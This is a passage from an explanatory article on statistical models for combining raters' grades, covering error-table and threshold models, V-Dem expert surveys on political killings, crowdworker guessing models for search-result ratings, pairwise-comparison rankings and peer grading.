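| Patient | Anaesthetist 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | EM | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
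| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

EM gives a probability of nearly 100% for the first four of these and 98% for the last. Five of the seven grades for patient 2 were 3, yet EM gives grade 4 a probability of 100%, while the Bayesian fit gives grade 3 a probability of 98%.

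The cause is a zero in the second anaesthetist's table. EM put five patients in true grade 3, and this anaesthetist had given all five a 3, so the estimated probability of the anaesthetist giving such a patient a 4 is zero. Patient 2 got a 4 from this anaesthetist, which rules out grade 3 whatever the other six grades were. The argument is circular, because the entry would not be zero if EM had put patient 2 in grade 3, and EM can't change an entry once it reaches zero.

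The Bayesian version avoids this with a prior that acts roughly like eight extra grades in each row, 4.8 of them correct and the rest spread over the wrong grades. With the same five patients, the chance of a 4 from the second anaesthetist would be about 8% instead of zero, and the other grades could outweigh it. That seems far more reasonable for five observations. But eight imaginary grades outweigh three real ones, so the estimates for the rare grades depend heavily on the prior. Pullin and colleagues chose its strength because it performed reasonably well in simulations, and the 98% for patient 2 partly reflects that choice.

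Pullin and colleagues recommend averaging over many plausible sets of values. When they used only the single best-fitting set, they got probabilities closer to 0 and 1, even though they had added a prior.

The Bayesian fit chose the raters' most common grade for 43 of the 45 patients. It broke a tie for patient 12 and differed from the most common grade only for patient 38. The model had little to correct because the five raters were fairly accurate and all graded every patient.

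When a model is uncertain about a label, it helps to keep the probabilities instead of only the most probable label. Han and colleagues simulated training a classifier on labels whose probabilities they knew. Training on the probabilities recovered the classifier's true settings much better than training on the most probable label. Even picking labels at random according to their probabilities worked better than taking the most probable one. The probabilities in this simulation were exact, however, and overconfident ones would lose part of the benefit.

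### When raters make the same mistake

Dawid and Skene's model, like the threshold model, assumes that raters err independently given the true grade. Suppose that each of five raters gives a 1 to 90% of patients whose true grade is 1 and to 10% of those whose true grade is 2, and that the two grades are equally common. If all five give a 1, the odds in favor of a true 1 under the model are $9^5$, or about 59,000 to 1. But if the raters all make the same errors because the form omits a symptom, five matching grades provide no more evidence than one, and the actual odds are 9 to 1.

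The anaesthetists all read the same form, so an omission could have misled them all. The model would then treat their shared error as the true grade. A rater who somehow graded the patient correctly would get a worse error table for it, and that rater's grades would count for less in the next disagreement. The model estimates the grade on which readers of the form tend to converge, which may not match the patient's health.

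The first anaesthetist's three readings also cast doubt on the assumption, since the model treats them as independent. In the table above, this anaesthetist gives a 3 to about two thirds of grade 3 patients and a 2 to the rest. If the readings were independent, all three would match for only about a third of those patients. They matched for four of the five patients that EM put in grade 3. One of the four was patient 12, whom this anaesthetist graded 2 all three times while every other anaesthetist gave a 3 or a 4. That looks more like a settled opinion than three separate mistakes, although five patients are too few to prove much.

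In a larger example, five dentists looked at X-rays of several thousand teeth and marked each tooth as healthy or decayed. Pullin and colleagues find that the first four were very accurate on healthy teeth and weaker on decayed ones, and that the fifth was the opposite. On 789 teeth, about 20% of the total, only the fifth dentist saw decay. Under the model, most of these are false alarms. But the ratings would look the same if that dentist was spotting early decay that the others had all learned to overlook, so somebody would have to examine the teeth to find out which is true.

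### Hard items

Raters can make mistakes on the same items because those items are harder, even if the raters share no habit and the form isn't misleading. A blurred X-ray, for example, makes every dentist less accurate.

Suppose that raters answer a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time on easy items and 60% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 77.5%. If a model applies that average to every item and five raters split 3 to 2, it gives the majority a 78% chance of being right. The true chance is 61%, because most 3–2 splits occur on hard items. Unanimous answers are wrong about 1.2% of the time, compared with the model's estimate of 0.2%. A fitted table would make these estimates even more overconfident, because some shared mistakes would be counted as correct and raise the raters' apparent accuracy.

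This kind of failure shows up in the ratings. In the example, all five raters agree on 43% of items, while the model with average accuracy predicts 28%. So one can test a model by comparing ratings simulated from it with the real ones, which statisticians call a posterior predictive check. They draw a set of parameter values from the fitted model, use it to simulate a complete set of ratings, calculate a summary statistic, and repeat this many times. If the statistic for the real ratings falls near the edge of the simulated values or outside them, the model fails to capture some feature of the data.

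Whether a check can reveal a problem with the model depends heavily on the summary it compares. Pullin and colleagues simulated the anaesthetists' data 1,000 times from the fitted model and compared the share of grades that were 2 with the share in the real data. The real share fell near the middle of the simulated ones, but it was almost certain to, because the model estimates the grade frequencies from the same data. They offer the check only as an illustration. Agreement is a better summary, and it shows no problem here either. All seven grades matched for 16 patients, and the 1979 tables predict about 14. With 45 patients, though, a moderate effect of difficulty would be hard to detect.

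Han and colleagues used more data: the dental X-rays and a set of sentence pairs for which nearly 200 crowdworkers had judged whether one sentence implied the other. For both, they counted the "yes" votes on each item. Dawid and Skene's model produced more items with a middling number of "yes" votes than the real data contained. The real raters agreed with each other more often than the model predicted, as one would expect if many items were easy and some were hard.

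Their own model gives each item three extra numbers. Rater $j$ answers item $i$ correctly with probability

$$\lambda_i + \frac{1-\lambda_i}{1 + e^{-\delta_i(\alpha_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the rater's skill, with separate values for items where the true answer is yes and where it is no. $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, $\delta_i$ is how sharply the item separates skilled raters from unskilled ones, and $\lambda_i$ allows for lucky guesses. Setting $\beta_i = 0$, $\delta_i = 1$ and $\lambda_i = 0$ for every item gives Dawid and Skene's model.

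The version that included difficulty and sharpness but not guessing predicted held-out ratings best on both data sets, and it closely matched the spread of votes. Error tables were still needed after accounting for difficulty. On the X-rays, models that gave each dentist a single accuracy for both healthy and decayed teeth did much worse. On the sentence pairs, no model did well on all the checks. Many crowdworkers had rated only a few pairs, and some seemed to answer without regard to the item.

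This model handles only two categories. For more, *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017) sorts the items into levels of difficulty and gives each rater a separate error table for each level. With four grades and two levels, that is 24 numbers per rater. The threshold model already accounts for one kind of difficulty without an extra term, because raters will disagree about an item when its quality lies close to their thresholds. But it would need an extra term for a blurred X-ray, which is hard to read wherever the tooth lies on the scale.

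## Experts grading countries: a separate set of thresholds for each rater

All five anaesthetists graded every patient, which made any two of them easy to compare. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has far less overlap between raters. Its experts grade countries on ordered scales for matters such as election violence and judicial independence, usually for every year since 1900. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology* that V-Dem has over 5,000 experts, with about five for each country and survey topic. Most of them grade only the country they know best, so comparing Norway with Peru means comparing grades from two panels that may share no members.

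Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested how well rater models cope with this. (IRT is item response theory, the family of test-scoring models to which the threshold model belongs.) They used a question about political killings, meaning killings by the state or its agents, without due process, to get rid of opponents. Experts choose one of five grades:

| Grade | Political killings in that country and year |
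|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic, and typically approved by top leaders |
| 2 | Frequent, and top leaders do little to prevent them |
| 3 | Occasional, and typically not approved by top leaders |
| 4 | A few isolated cases, not approved by top leaders |
| 5 | None |

For this question, 1,048 experts graded an average of about two countries each. Individual experts graded between one and 27 countries, so a few people with long lists raise the average. The average expert covered 83 years, but most of those grades repeat the previous year's. If we merge each year in which no expert on the country changed a grade with the year before, the average expert has about 15 separate judgments.

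The experts mostly agree about trends, but their grades differ. All of them gave Germany a 1 during the Holocaust and a 5 in recent years, but they differ on the years in between. Nearly all the experts on Russia see more systematic killing under Stalin than under the tsars or in the late Soviet period, though their grades for each period vary widely. For many years in Russia and Turkey, the 95% confidence interval around the mean covers the whole scale, so we can't tell from the mean whether anything changed.

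### Six models

Marquardt and Pemstein use the formula from the worked example in all six of their models, but write each fraction $(c_{jk} - z)/s_j$ as $\tau_{jk} - \beta_j z$.

Here $\beta_j = 1/s_j$ is expert $j$'s reliability, and $\tau_{jk} = c_{jk}/s_j$ is a threshold measured in units of that expert's noise. If $\beta_j = 0$, the expert's grades don't depend on the country's record.

Three of the models fix every expert's reliability at 1, and the other three estimate it. Within each group of three, the models treat thresholds differently:

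| Thresholds | Formula | Numbers per expert, reliability fixed | Numbers per expert, reliability estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | $\tau_k$ | 0 | 1 |
| One shift per expert | $\tau_k - \kappa_j$ | 1 | 2 |
| A full set per expert | $\tau_{jk}$ | 4 | 5 |

The shift $\kappa_j$ moves all of an expert's thresholds by the same amount. A positive value makes the expert lenient and a negative one makes the expert severe.

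Giving each expert a full set of thresholds is more realistic, but it means estimating five numbers from only about 15 judgments, many of which repeat the same grade. An expert on Canada may never have had a reason to give a 1 or a 2. In the single-shift model, that expert's strictness about 4s and 5s also determines their lower thresholds, but in the full model those thresholds have to be estimated almost entirely from other experts' grades.

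### Two experts who agree on "worst" but not on "best"

A single shift can represent an expert who is stricter than average by the same amount everywhere, but not one who is strict only about the top grade. Experts could differ over the top grade even though "none" sounds clear-cut. Pemstein and colleagues note that when nobody knows of any killings, one expert may give the top grade while another still doubts that the authorities fully respect the right to life.

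Suppose experts P and Q agree on what counts as systematic killing, but Q is more demanding about the top grade. For simplicity, both have noise of 1.

| Threshold | P | Q | Q according to a single shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between grades 1 and 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Between grades 4 and 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

A shift has to raise both thresholds equally, so the fitted shift is halfway between the two that Q's thresholds need. The model treats a 1 from Q as a quality below −1.0, but Q gives a 1 only below −1.5, so the worst countries look better than they are. It treats a 5 as a quality above 1.5, but Q gives a 5 only above 2.0, so the best countries look worse than they are. If Q grades mostly peaceful countries, the fitted shift will be closer to 1, which moves most of the error to the bottom of the scale.

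The single-shift model can match Q's thresholds if it also estimates each expert's reliability. On the quality scale, an expert's thresholds lie at $(\tau_k - \kappa_j)/\beta_j$, so a lower reliability spreads them further apart. With a shift of −0.43 and a reliability of 0.71, Q's two thresholds are exactly −1.5 and 2.0. But a reliability of 0.71 means noise of 1.4, so the model would treat Q's unusually wide scale as inconsistency and give Q's impressions about half the weight of P's, although Q is just as consistent. With real data, the fit would fall somewhere between misplacing Q's thresholds and underestimating Q's reliability.

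Something like this may have happened with Germany, which scored lower under the single-shift models than under the others. Marquardt and Pemstein suggest that the experts on Germany might really be more lenient than most, or that the country's mix of terrible and peaceful periods might have distorted the model's estimates. The grades alone could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Two layers of pulling

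The worked example showed how a model can pull each rater's thresholds towards the group's. V-Dem does this in two layers, an approach usually called hierarchical clustering. Each expert's thresholds cluster around the average for experts on the same country, and the country averages cluster around a world average. Marquardt and Pemstein's reason is that experts get used to the country they study. Someone who studies a violent state may call killings "occasional" when an outsider would call them "frequent".

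In the current version, the standard deviation is 0.2 in each layer, so two experts on the same country typically differ by about 0.28 on any one threshold, and two experts on different countries by about 0.40. If one expert on Peru also grades a second country, the comparison helps estimate that expert's thresholds and, through the country average, those of the other experts on Peru.

### What changed for real countries

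On the real grades, the six models gave similar estimates, with correlations ranging from 0.89 to 0.99. Estimating reliability made the most visible difference, narrowing the intervals considerably for Russia and for Germany before the First World War.

One expert graded the Stalin years as Russia's freest. The models assume that no rater uses the scale in reverse, so they can only lower their estimate of this expert's reliability towards zero, which gives the grades little weight.

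A Canadian case is harder to judge. One expert rated killings in Canada as occasional until the 1960s, while all the others gave the country a 5 from 1900 onwards. Marquardt and Pemstein read this as a sign of low reliability. But the same pattern would appear if Canada's record had actually improved and the lone expert had high upper thresholds, while the others' were too low to register the change. A model with a full set of thresholds for each expert can represent this explanation. However, it pulls each expert's thresholds towards those of the other experts on Canada, so it needs more evidence to estimate thresholds that differ this much.

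Marquardt and Pemstein count the narrower intervals as a point in favor of the models. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true value, and nobody can check that for political killing in 1930s Russia because the true level is unknown.

### Simulated experts with known answers

To get cases with known answers, Marquardt and Pemstein simulated the experts' grades. They rescaled each country's average real grade and treated it as the country's true quality. They kept the real pattern of who graded what, so the simulated experts overlapped as little as the real ones. The average thresholds were −0.88, −0.31, 0.14 and 0.83.

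They then varied how much the experts differed. Reliability could be the same for everyone, vary moderately or vary greatly. In the last case about one expert in six graded backwards, which Marquardt and Pemstein call a nightmare scenario. There were seven settings for the thresholds:

- no differences between experts;
- a single shift per expert, moderate or large;
- random differences at each threshold, moderate or large;
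- random differences that all went in the same direction for any one expert, moderate or large.

The combinations gave 21 kinds of data. The researchers simulated each kind three times, fitted all six models, and compared the models' squared errors with those of the plain mean.

| How the simulated experts differed | Which method came closest to the truth |
|---|---|
| Little or moderately | Most models were about as good as the mean |
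| Greatly in reliability, with no threshold differences or random ones | Full thresholds with estimated reliability |
| Greatly in overall strictness | A single shift, sometimes by a small margin |

Estimating a full set of thresholds and a reliability for each expert was therefore a safe choice. It lost little when experts were alike and gained a lot when some were unreliable. According to the paper's introduction, full thresholds do better when differences between experts are fairly small, and single shifts do better when they are large. In the detailed results and the conclusion, single shifts have this advantage only when the large differences run in the same direction across an expert's thresholds. When the differences were large but random from one threshold to the next, the single-shift models were often worse than models that ignored scale differences.

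The single shift also did better partly because of the prior settings. Marquardt and Pemstein used a standard deviation of 0.5 in each layer for shifts but only 0.25 for full thresholds, while the true value was 1 in the simulations with the largest shifts. Both models therefore estimated the experts' thresholds as too similar, especially the full-threshold model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one number instead of four. Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that drastic shifts can overwhelm their restricted thresholds, but they think real experts are very unlikely to differ that much. V-Dem now uses 0.2, which is even tighter.

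These simulations also favored the models in one respect. The simulated experts' thresholds clustered by country, just as the models assumed.

### A harder test, with the median included

Marquardt and Pemstein removed that advantage in the later simulations described in the worked example, and pulling still helped. Models without pulling probably did poorly because each expert had graded too little to support separate estimates.

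The later study added the bootstrapped mean, which redraws a country's grades at random many times, allowing repeats, and takes the mean of each redraw. The center of those means is close to the ordinary average, and their spread gives an interval. Marquardt and Pemstein found that when experts differed little, the bootstrapped mean was about as accurate as the clustered models. However, its 95% intervals contained the true value less often than the models' intervals did, even in the easy cases with normally distributed qualities. The models' intervals were also narrower on the real data.

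Aldrich–McKelvey scaling gives each expert a shift and a stretch, so it is more flexible than a single shift but less flexible than a full set of thresholds. It could represent Q's wide scale without treating Q as careless. With clustering, it was about as accurate as full thresholds, although its intervals missed the true value more often in some conditions. This suggests that most of the gain in accuracy comes from a shift, a stretch and some pulling, and that placing every threshold freely adds little.

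The median did slightly better in only one situation, where true qualities were spread evenly along the scale, grades rose linearly with quality, and experts made small errors. Those conditions are close to the ones Lindstädt and colleagues simulated when they recommended the median. The median is also coarse with real data. Turkey's mean grade for political killings improves gradually between 1980 and 2001, while the median jumps once, in 1990.

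### Why panels need items in common

Panels need overlap for the same reason that single raters do. If five experts give country X a 4 and five others give country Y a 3, X may have the better record or Y's experts may be stricter. More grades can't settle which is true if each panel grades only its original country.

Suppose one of Y's experts also grades X and gives it a 3. That grade is evidence that the two countries are alike and that X's panel is more lenient. It is only as good as that expert's knowledge of X, but it is the only evidence available.

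V-Dem calls such people bridge coders. Coppedge and colleagues give their number as about 600 in one place and 700 in another, out of more than 5,000 experts. Each covers 2.5 countries on average. V-Dem at first encouraged them to pick countries with distinctive histories, because varied cases reveal more of an expert's thresholds. It now asks them to grade countries that have few bridge coders, which better connects the weakly linked panels to the rest.

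Another 350 experts graded several extra countries for a single date, usually in 2012. Sometimes these experts saw a country differently from its own panel, and its score jumped for that one year. V-Dem now uses the extra grades to estimate thresholds but not to calculate the country's published score. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that this method counts the panel's own grades for that year twice and discards information that would in principle make the country's score more accurate.

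Long runs of identical grades can make a few links look stronger or weaker than they are. V-Dem's website lets experts drag one grade across many years at once. If the model counted each year separately, 70 years of straight 5s from a whole panel would look like 70 independent agreements and make the experts seem extraordinarily reliable. So V-Dem treats any period in which no expert changes a grade as one observation. Coppedge and colleagues find that this also gives the bridge coders more weight.

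### Imaginary countries

*Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys* explains that V-Dem's scales are hard to align because few people can grade a second country well. Since 2016, V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Each contains everything an expert needs to choose a grade, so an expert on Norway and an expert on Peru can both grade it.

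V-Dem tries to write each vignette so that it falls on the line between two grades, because that is where an expert's grade is most informative about their threshold. Suppose two experts have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and their thresholds for a grade lie 0.5 apart. On a vignette halfway between the two thresholds, the lenient expert gives the higher grade 60% of the time and the strict one 40%. On a vignette 2.5 units further up, the lenient expert gives it 99.7% of the time and the strict one 98.8%, so it would take a very large number of grades to tell them apart.

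The model treats a vignette as an ordinary item with many raters. Experts don't have to grade vignettes, and those who do usually see them for about a fifth of their questions. After each yearly update, V-Dem rewrites some of the vignettes that experts placed in inconsistent orders.

The method works only if experts apply the same thresholds to imaginary countries as to real ones. Experts may also change their thresholds from one real country to the next. Pemstein and colleagues raise that possibility and are considering ways to allow for it, but for now they assume that each expert uses a single set of thresholds for all countries.

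### Countries with no links

Depending on the question, between one and three countries still have no connection to the rest. The usual prior, which gives every country an expected quality of 0, pulls these countries towards the middle of the scale. Poorly linked countries have the same problem to a lesser degree, including several northern European countries with perfect or nearly perfect grades.

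With the usual prior, for example, the Netherlands' estimated freedom from political killings fell in 2013–14, even though that was the only period for which all its experts agreed that there were no killings. Some experts had left the panel by then, so the prior probably pulled the estimate more strongly towards the middle.

V-Dem solves this by centering the prior for each country and period on the average grade it received, weighted by how confident experts said they were in each grade. V-Dem rescales these averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this prior, the Dutch estimate for 2013–14 became the country's highest.

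The prior has a standard deviation of 1, so by the weighting formula in the worked example it counts roughly as much as one more expert of ordinary reliability who always repeats the panel's average. The model can move away from that average when a country has good links to the others, but if the links are weak, it mostly falls back on the average it was meant to improve on, and a lenient panel stays uncorrected. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge this and can't rule out that some scores are still not comparable between countries.

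Grades also need to stay comparable over time as panel members change. Experts who joined after the first round of grading originally graded only the years from 2005. If their thresholds differed from those of the people they replaced, a country's score could change simply because its panel had changed. Since the 2020 release, V-Dem has asked newcomers to grade 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. In the years both groups grade, these newcomers agree more closely with longer-serving experts than earlier newcomers did. This suggests that showing raters the full range of cases can make their thresholds more similar before any model corrects for the differences.

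V-Dem also checks for misfit. It predicts each expert's latest grades from that expert's past thresholds and reliability and the other experts' new grades, then measures how far the actual grades differ from the predicted ones.

How much panels differ seems to depend on what they are grading. *Comparative research is harder than we thought* found that comparisons between world regions failed on all eleven dimensions of an expert survey on election integrity. Leslie, Polk and colleagues (2023) used vignettes to study experts in Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel and the United States who placed political parties on an economic left–right scale. They found no systematic differences large enough to be of interest. Perhaps experts around the world agree more on what left and right mean than on what makes an election fair, but the two studies also used different methods.

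## Search-result ratings: finding raters who guess

V-Dem's experts mostly grade countries they have studied, but a crowdworker paid by the task may not read the item at all. Guessing produces a different kind of error from noisy judgment. Someone who skims an excellent answer might call it moderate but will rarely call it bad, while someone who guesses is as likely to call it bad as good. The threshold model can describe both raters only by giving them large noise values. Lakshminarayanan and Teh modeled guessing separately and tested this approach on crowdworkers' ratings of search results.

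### A noisy reading or a guess

Each crowdworker saw a search query and a web page, and graded how relevant the page was. In the model, rater $j$ rates in earnest with probability $e_j$ and guesses the rest of the time. An earnest rating follows the threshold model. A guess is equally likely to be any of the $K$ grades, regardless of the page.

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that rater $j$, reading page $i$ in earnest, would give the grade they actually gave. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rating was earnest is

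$$g_{ij} = \frac{e_j\,p_{ij}}{e_j\,p_{ij} + (1-e_j)/K}.$$

Suppose a page has an estimated quality of 4 on a five-point scale. A rater has noise of 0.5 and rates in earnest 80% of the time.

| Grade given | Probability if earnest | Probability if guessing | Chance that this was a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.157 | 0.2 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.2 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 97% |
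| 1 | under 0.000001 | 0.2 | nearly 100% |

The verdict depends on the rater's noise. If it were 1 instead of 0.5, the chance that a 2 was a guess would be only 45%, because a rater that noisy sometimes gives a 2 in earnest. (The paper's own update uses the height of the bell curve in place of $p_{ij}$, which makes distant grades slightly less suspicious.)

The rater's $e_j$ is then the average of $g_{ij}$ over everything they rated, and the procedure repeats until the numbers settle. The same probabilities enter the estimate of each page's quality. Statisticians call $1/s_j^2$ the rater's precision, and the weight of a rating is now its precision multiplied by the chance that it was earnest:

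$$\hat z_i = \frac{0.1\mu + \sum_j g_{ij}\,x_{ij}/s_j^2}{0.1 + \sum_j g_{ij}/s_j^2}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the estimated impression behind the rating, $\mu$ is the middle of the scale, and 0.1 is the small weight of the prior. Suppose three raters like the one above give a page 4, 4 and 2. The mean is 3.3, and weighting by precision alone gives about the same, since the raters are equally precise. With the guess probabilities included, the 2 gets very little weight and the estimate is about 3.9. The outvoted rater may be the only one who read the page, which has to be judged from their record on other pages.

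This model gives all raters the same fixed thresholds. Lakshminarayanan and Teh considered estimating separate thresholds for each rater, but the qualities might then not be on the same scale as the grades. That would have been awkward because they planned to measure squared distance from experts' grades. Priors can anchor the scale in place of fixed thresholds, as they do in V-Dem.

The drawback is that strictness is counted as noise. Suppose a rater's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the rater also grades every page a full step low. If the other raters determine the pages' qualities, this rater's average squared error is $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$ instead of 0.25. The rater's precision falls from 4 to 0.8, so a rater who is as consistent as the others gets a fifth of their weight.

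### Two collections of search results

The first collection comes from the search company Yandex. It has 40,340 ratings by 51 crowdworkers, who judged 10,462 pairs of a query and a page on a five-point scale. Yandex's in-house experts also graded every pair, and their grades serve as the reference. The second collection comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems. It has 91,783 ratings by 762 crowdworkers, who judged 20,026 pairs on a three-point scale. Only about 3,300 of those pairs have reference grades.

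Both collections have around four ratings per pair, but Yandex has much more data on each rater. The average Yandex rater graded about 790 pairs, compared with about 120 for the average TREC rater.

| Method | Yandex, squared error | Yandex, correlation | TREC, squared error | TREC, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.866 | 0.604 | 0.854 | 0.318 |
| Median | 0.775 | 0.638 | 0.746 | 0.336 |
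| Mean | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.359 |
| Dawid and Skene's error tables | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0.423 |
| Guessing model | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.318 |
| Guessing model with item difficulty | 0.654 | 0.667 | 0.606 | 0.413 |

The best version of the guessing model cuts the squared error by about 7% compared with the mean on both collections, and by a quarter or more compared with majority vote. On Yandex, nearly all of the gain over the mean comes from placing the estimates at better points on the scale, because the correlation with the experts barely changes. If we shifted and stretched each method's estimates to fit the experts as closely as possible, the remaining squared error would be proportional to one minus the squared correlation, and the model's would be only 0.7% below the mean's. A search engine that only has to rank pages would therefore gain almost nothing, and a standard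 score for the order of the results is 0.951 for both methods.

On TREC the model does improve the ordering, but only if it also estimates how difficult each item is, by multiplying every rater's precision by a factor for the item. Without that factor, the model is worse than the mean on both measures. Lakshminarayanan and Teh write that their model beats the mean, median and majority vote on all measures, but this is true only of the versions that estimate difficulty. A user could not have known beforehand from the ratings themselves that difficulty mattered for TREC and not for Yandex, although a check on held-out ratings might have shown it.

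Dawid and Skene's error tables have a slightly higher correlation on TREC, 0.423 against 0.413. They may do well here because they are small when there are only three grades and because they can represent a strict rater, which fixed thresholds cannot.

### Adding random raters

Lakshminarayanan and Teh then added fake raters to the Yandex data. They gave each pair up to nine extra ratings, drawn uniformly at random from the five grades, and assigned each fake rater about as many ratings as a real one had. With nine extra ratings per pair, about 70% of all ratings were random, and a page that four real raters graded 5 would average about 3.6.

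The mean, median and majority vote got much worse as the number of fake ratings grew. Models that estimate each rater's reliability were less affected, and the guessing model was affected least. An ablation, which removes parts of a model to see what each contributes, showed that the guessing component made the model robust to the fake ratings. Among the versions with that component, the one that used thresholds did better than the one that treated grades as plain numbers.

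A noise value alone is probably too weak a defense because it never brings a guesser's weight down to zero. If page qualities average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, someone who picks uniformly at random from five grades has an average squared error of about 3. Their precision is therefore about a third, compared with 1 for an earnest rater with noise of 1. Nine such guessers would have a combined weight of 3, compared with about 4 for the earnest raters. With a guessing component, $e_j$ can fall almost to zero, which brings the guesser's weight almost to zero too.

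The test favors the model, because the fake raters guess in exactly the way the model assumes. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) examined two sets of ratings in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. Most spammers gave ratings similar to everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, so their ratings were less random than those of honest raters.

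A model called MACE comes closer to this behavior by estimating a separate guessing pattern for each rater. When Fleisig and colleagues added fake raters who always gave the most common answer, MACE found all of them in a set of chatbot safety ratings. On a survey of crowdworkers, it did worse than a rule that flags nobody. Most answers in the survey clustered around one grade, so raters who always gave that grade seemed competent.

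### Guessing between two outputs

Many evaluations of generative AI have raters pick the better of two outputs instead of grading each one. This avoids the problem of strictness, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can pick the same winner, but the result doesn't show whether the winner was any good. Guessing remains a problem. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. If 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models studied would move five places in the ranking.

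Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add guessing to the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning such choices into a ranking. Each item has a strength $a_i$, and an earnest rater prefers item $i$ to item $k$ with probability $a_i/(a_i+a_k)$. In their version, called BBQ, rater $r$ also has a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } k) = q_r\,\frac{a_i}{a_i+a_k} + (1-q_r)\,\frac{1}{2}.$$

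The update for guesses has the same form as before, but each comparison gives less information about the rater. Suppose earnest raters choose the better of two outputs 90% of the time, and this rater is earnest 80% of the time. If they choose the worse one, the chance that they guessed is 56%, compared with 97% for a grade two steps off in the search example. BBQ therefore needs many comparisons from each rater, and with few raters or few comparisons it performs about the same as a Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality.

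Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on eight data sets, made up of six collections and two subsets of one of them. The largest has 105,220 comparisons of language models by 1,977 people. For each data set, they resampled the raters up to 10,000 times and counted how often the resulting ranking had the same winner as a reference ranking. Crowd-BT, shown in the table, is an older model that also estimates rater quality.

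| Data set | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (HUMAINE) | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Image compression, all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

In the image study, 50 of the 112 raters had passed tests of color vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality. Adding the other 62 doubled the data but made the plain model perform much worse, while BBQ performed almost as well as before. With only the unscreened raters, though, BBQ failed to identify the winner 39% of the time.

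BBQ's advantage is mainly in finding the winner. The two methods match the whole reference ranking almost equally well. On the full image data, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) is 0.921 for both BBQ and the plain model. The gap in finding the winner also depends on the settings. With a stronger prior on the items' strengths, the plain model found the winner 99.5% of the time, but its overall ranking got worse, with tau falling from 0.924 to 0.904. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study, as they disclose.

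The model's estimates of rater quality also correlated with how often raters agreed with the final ranking (0.72 for the unscreened group). This is weak evidence that the model identifies good raters, because it estimates quality from agreement.

### Guesses that look like careful grades

Students who guess when grading each other's essays can try to avoid detection by reporting something near the class average instead of a random grade, since the average is rarely far from what a careful grader would give. *Better Peer Grading Through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) models this by giving each student a bias, a reliability and a probability of making an effort. A low-effort grade usually comes from a bell curve around the class average, and occasionally from anywhere on the scale.

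The researchers fitted the model to four runs of a university course on the ethics of computing. In each run, about 120 students wrote 11 essays, and four or five classmates graded each essay from 0 to 5 on four criteria. There were too few staff grades to check the results directly, so they tested how well the model predicted peer grades they had held back. Removing the effort component made the predictions significantly worse in the first two runs but not in the last two. The researchers suggest this is because the later classes did more to discourage low effort.

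The model allowed for bias, so it could correct a harsh student's grades instead of treating them as unreliable. But effort was hard to estimate. A careful student gives an average essay an average grade, so many grades contain no evidence about effort. In simulated classes, the estimated effort probabilities correlated at only 0.3 with the true ones after one week of grading, compared with 0.6 for reliability. With more weeks, the correlations rose to about 0.7 and 0.9. The effort estimates also got much worse when the model assumed the wrong spread for low-effort grades.

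### When discounting pays

How much weighting can help depends on how much the raters differ in reliability. Suppose three raters have noise of 0.5 and a fourth has noise of 0.7. If we knew these values exactly, the best weights would reduce the typical error of the combined score by only 4% compared with a plain average. If the fourth rater's noise were 2, the best weights would reduce the error by almost half. In practice we have to estimate the weights, and errors in those estimates could easily erase a 4% gain. This fits the image study, where modeling rater quality added one percentage point with screened raters and 24 with everyone included.

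Each rater also has to give enough ratings to tell the good raters from the bad, but past a certain point, knowing more about the raters stops helping. In the simulations by Zarkoob and colleagues, extra weeks of grading gave much better estimates of each student's reliability but hardly improved the essays' grades. With four grades per essay, most of the remaining error came from the small number of grades. Adding graders helped much more, reducing the average error from 0.52 with one grader per essay to 0.41 with four and below 0.2 with 32. A teaching assistant working alone had an average error of 0.48. A project with a few decent raters per item will therefore often gain more from collecting more ratings than from using a better statistical model.

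### Simpler rules, and what they do to strict raters

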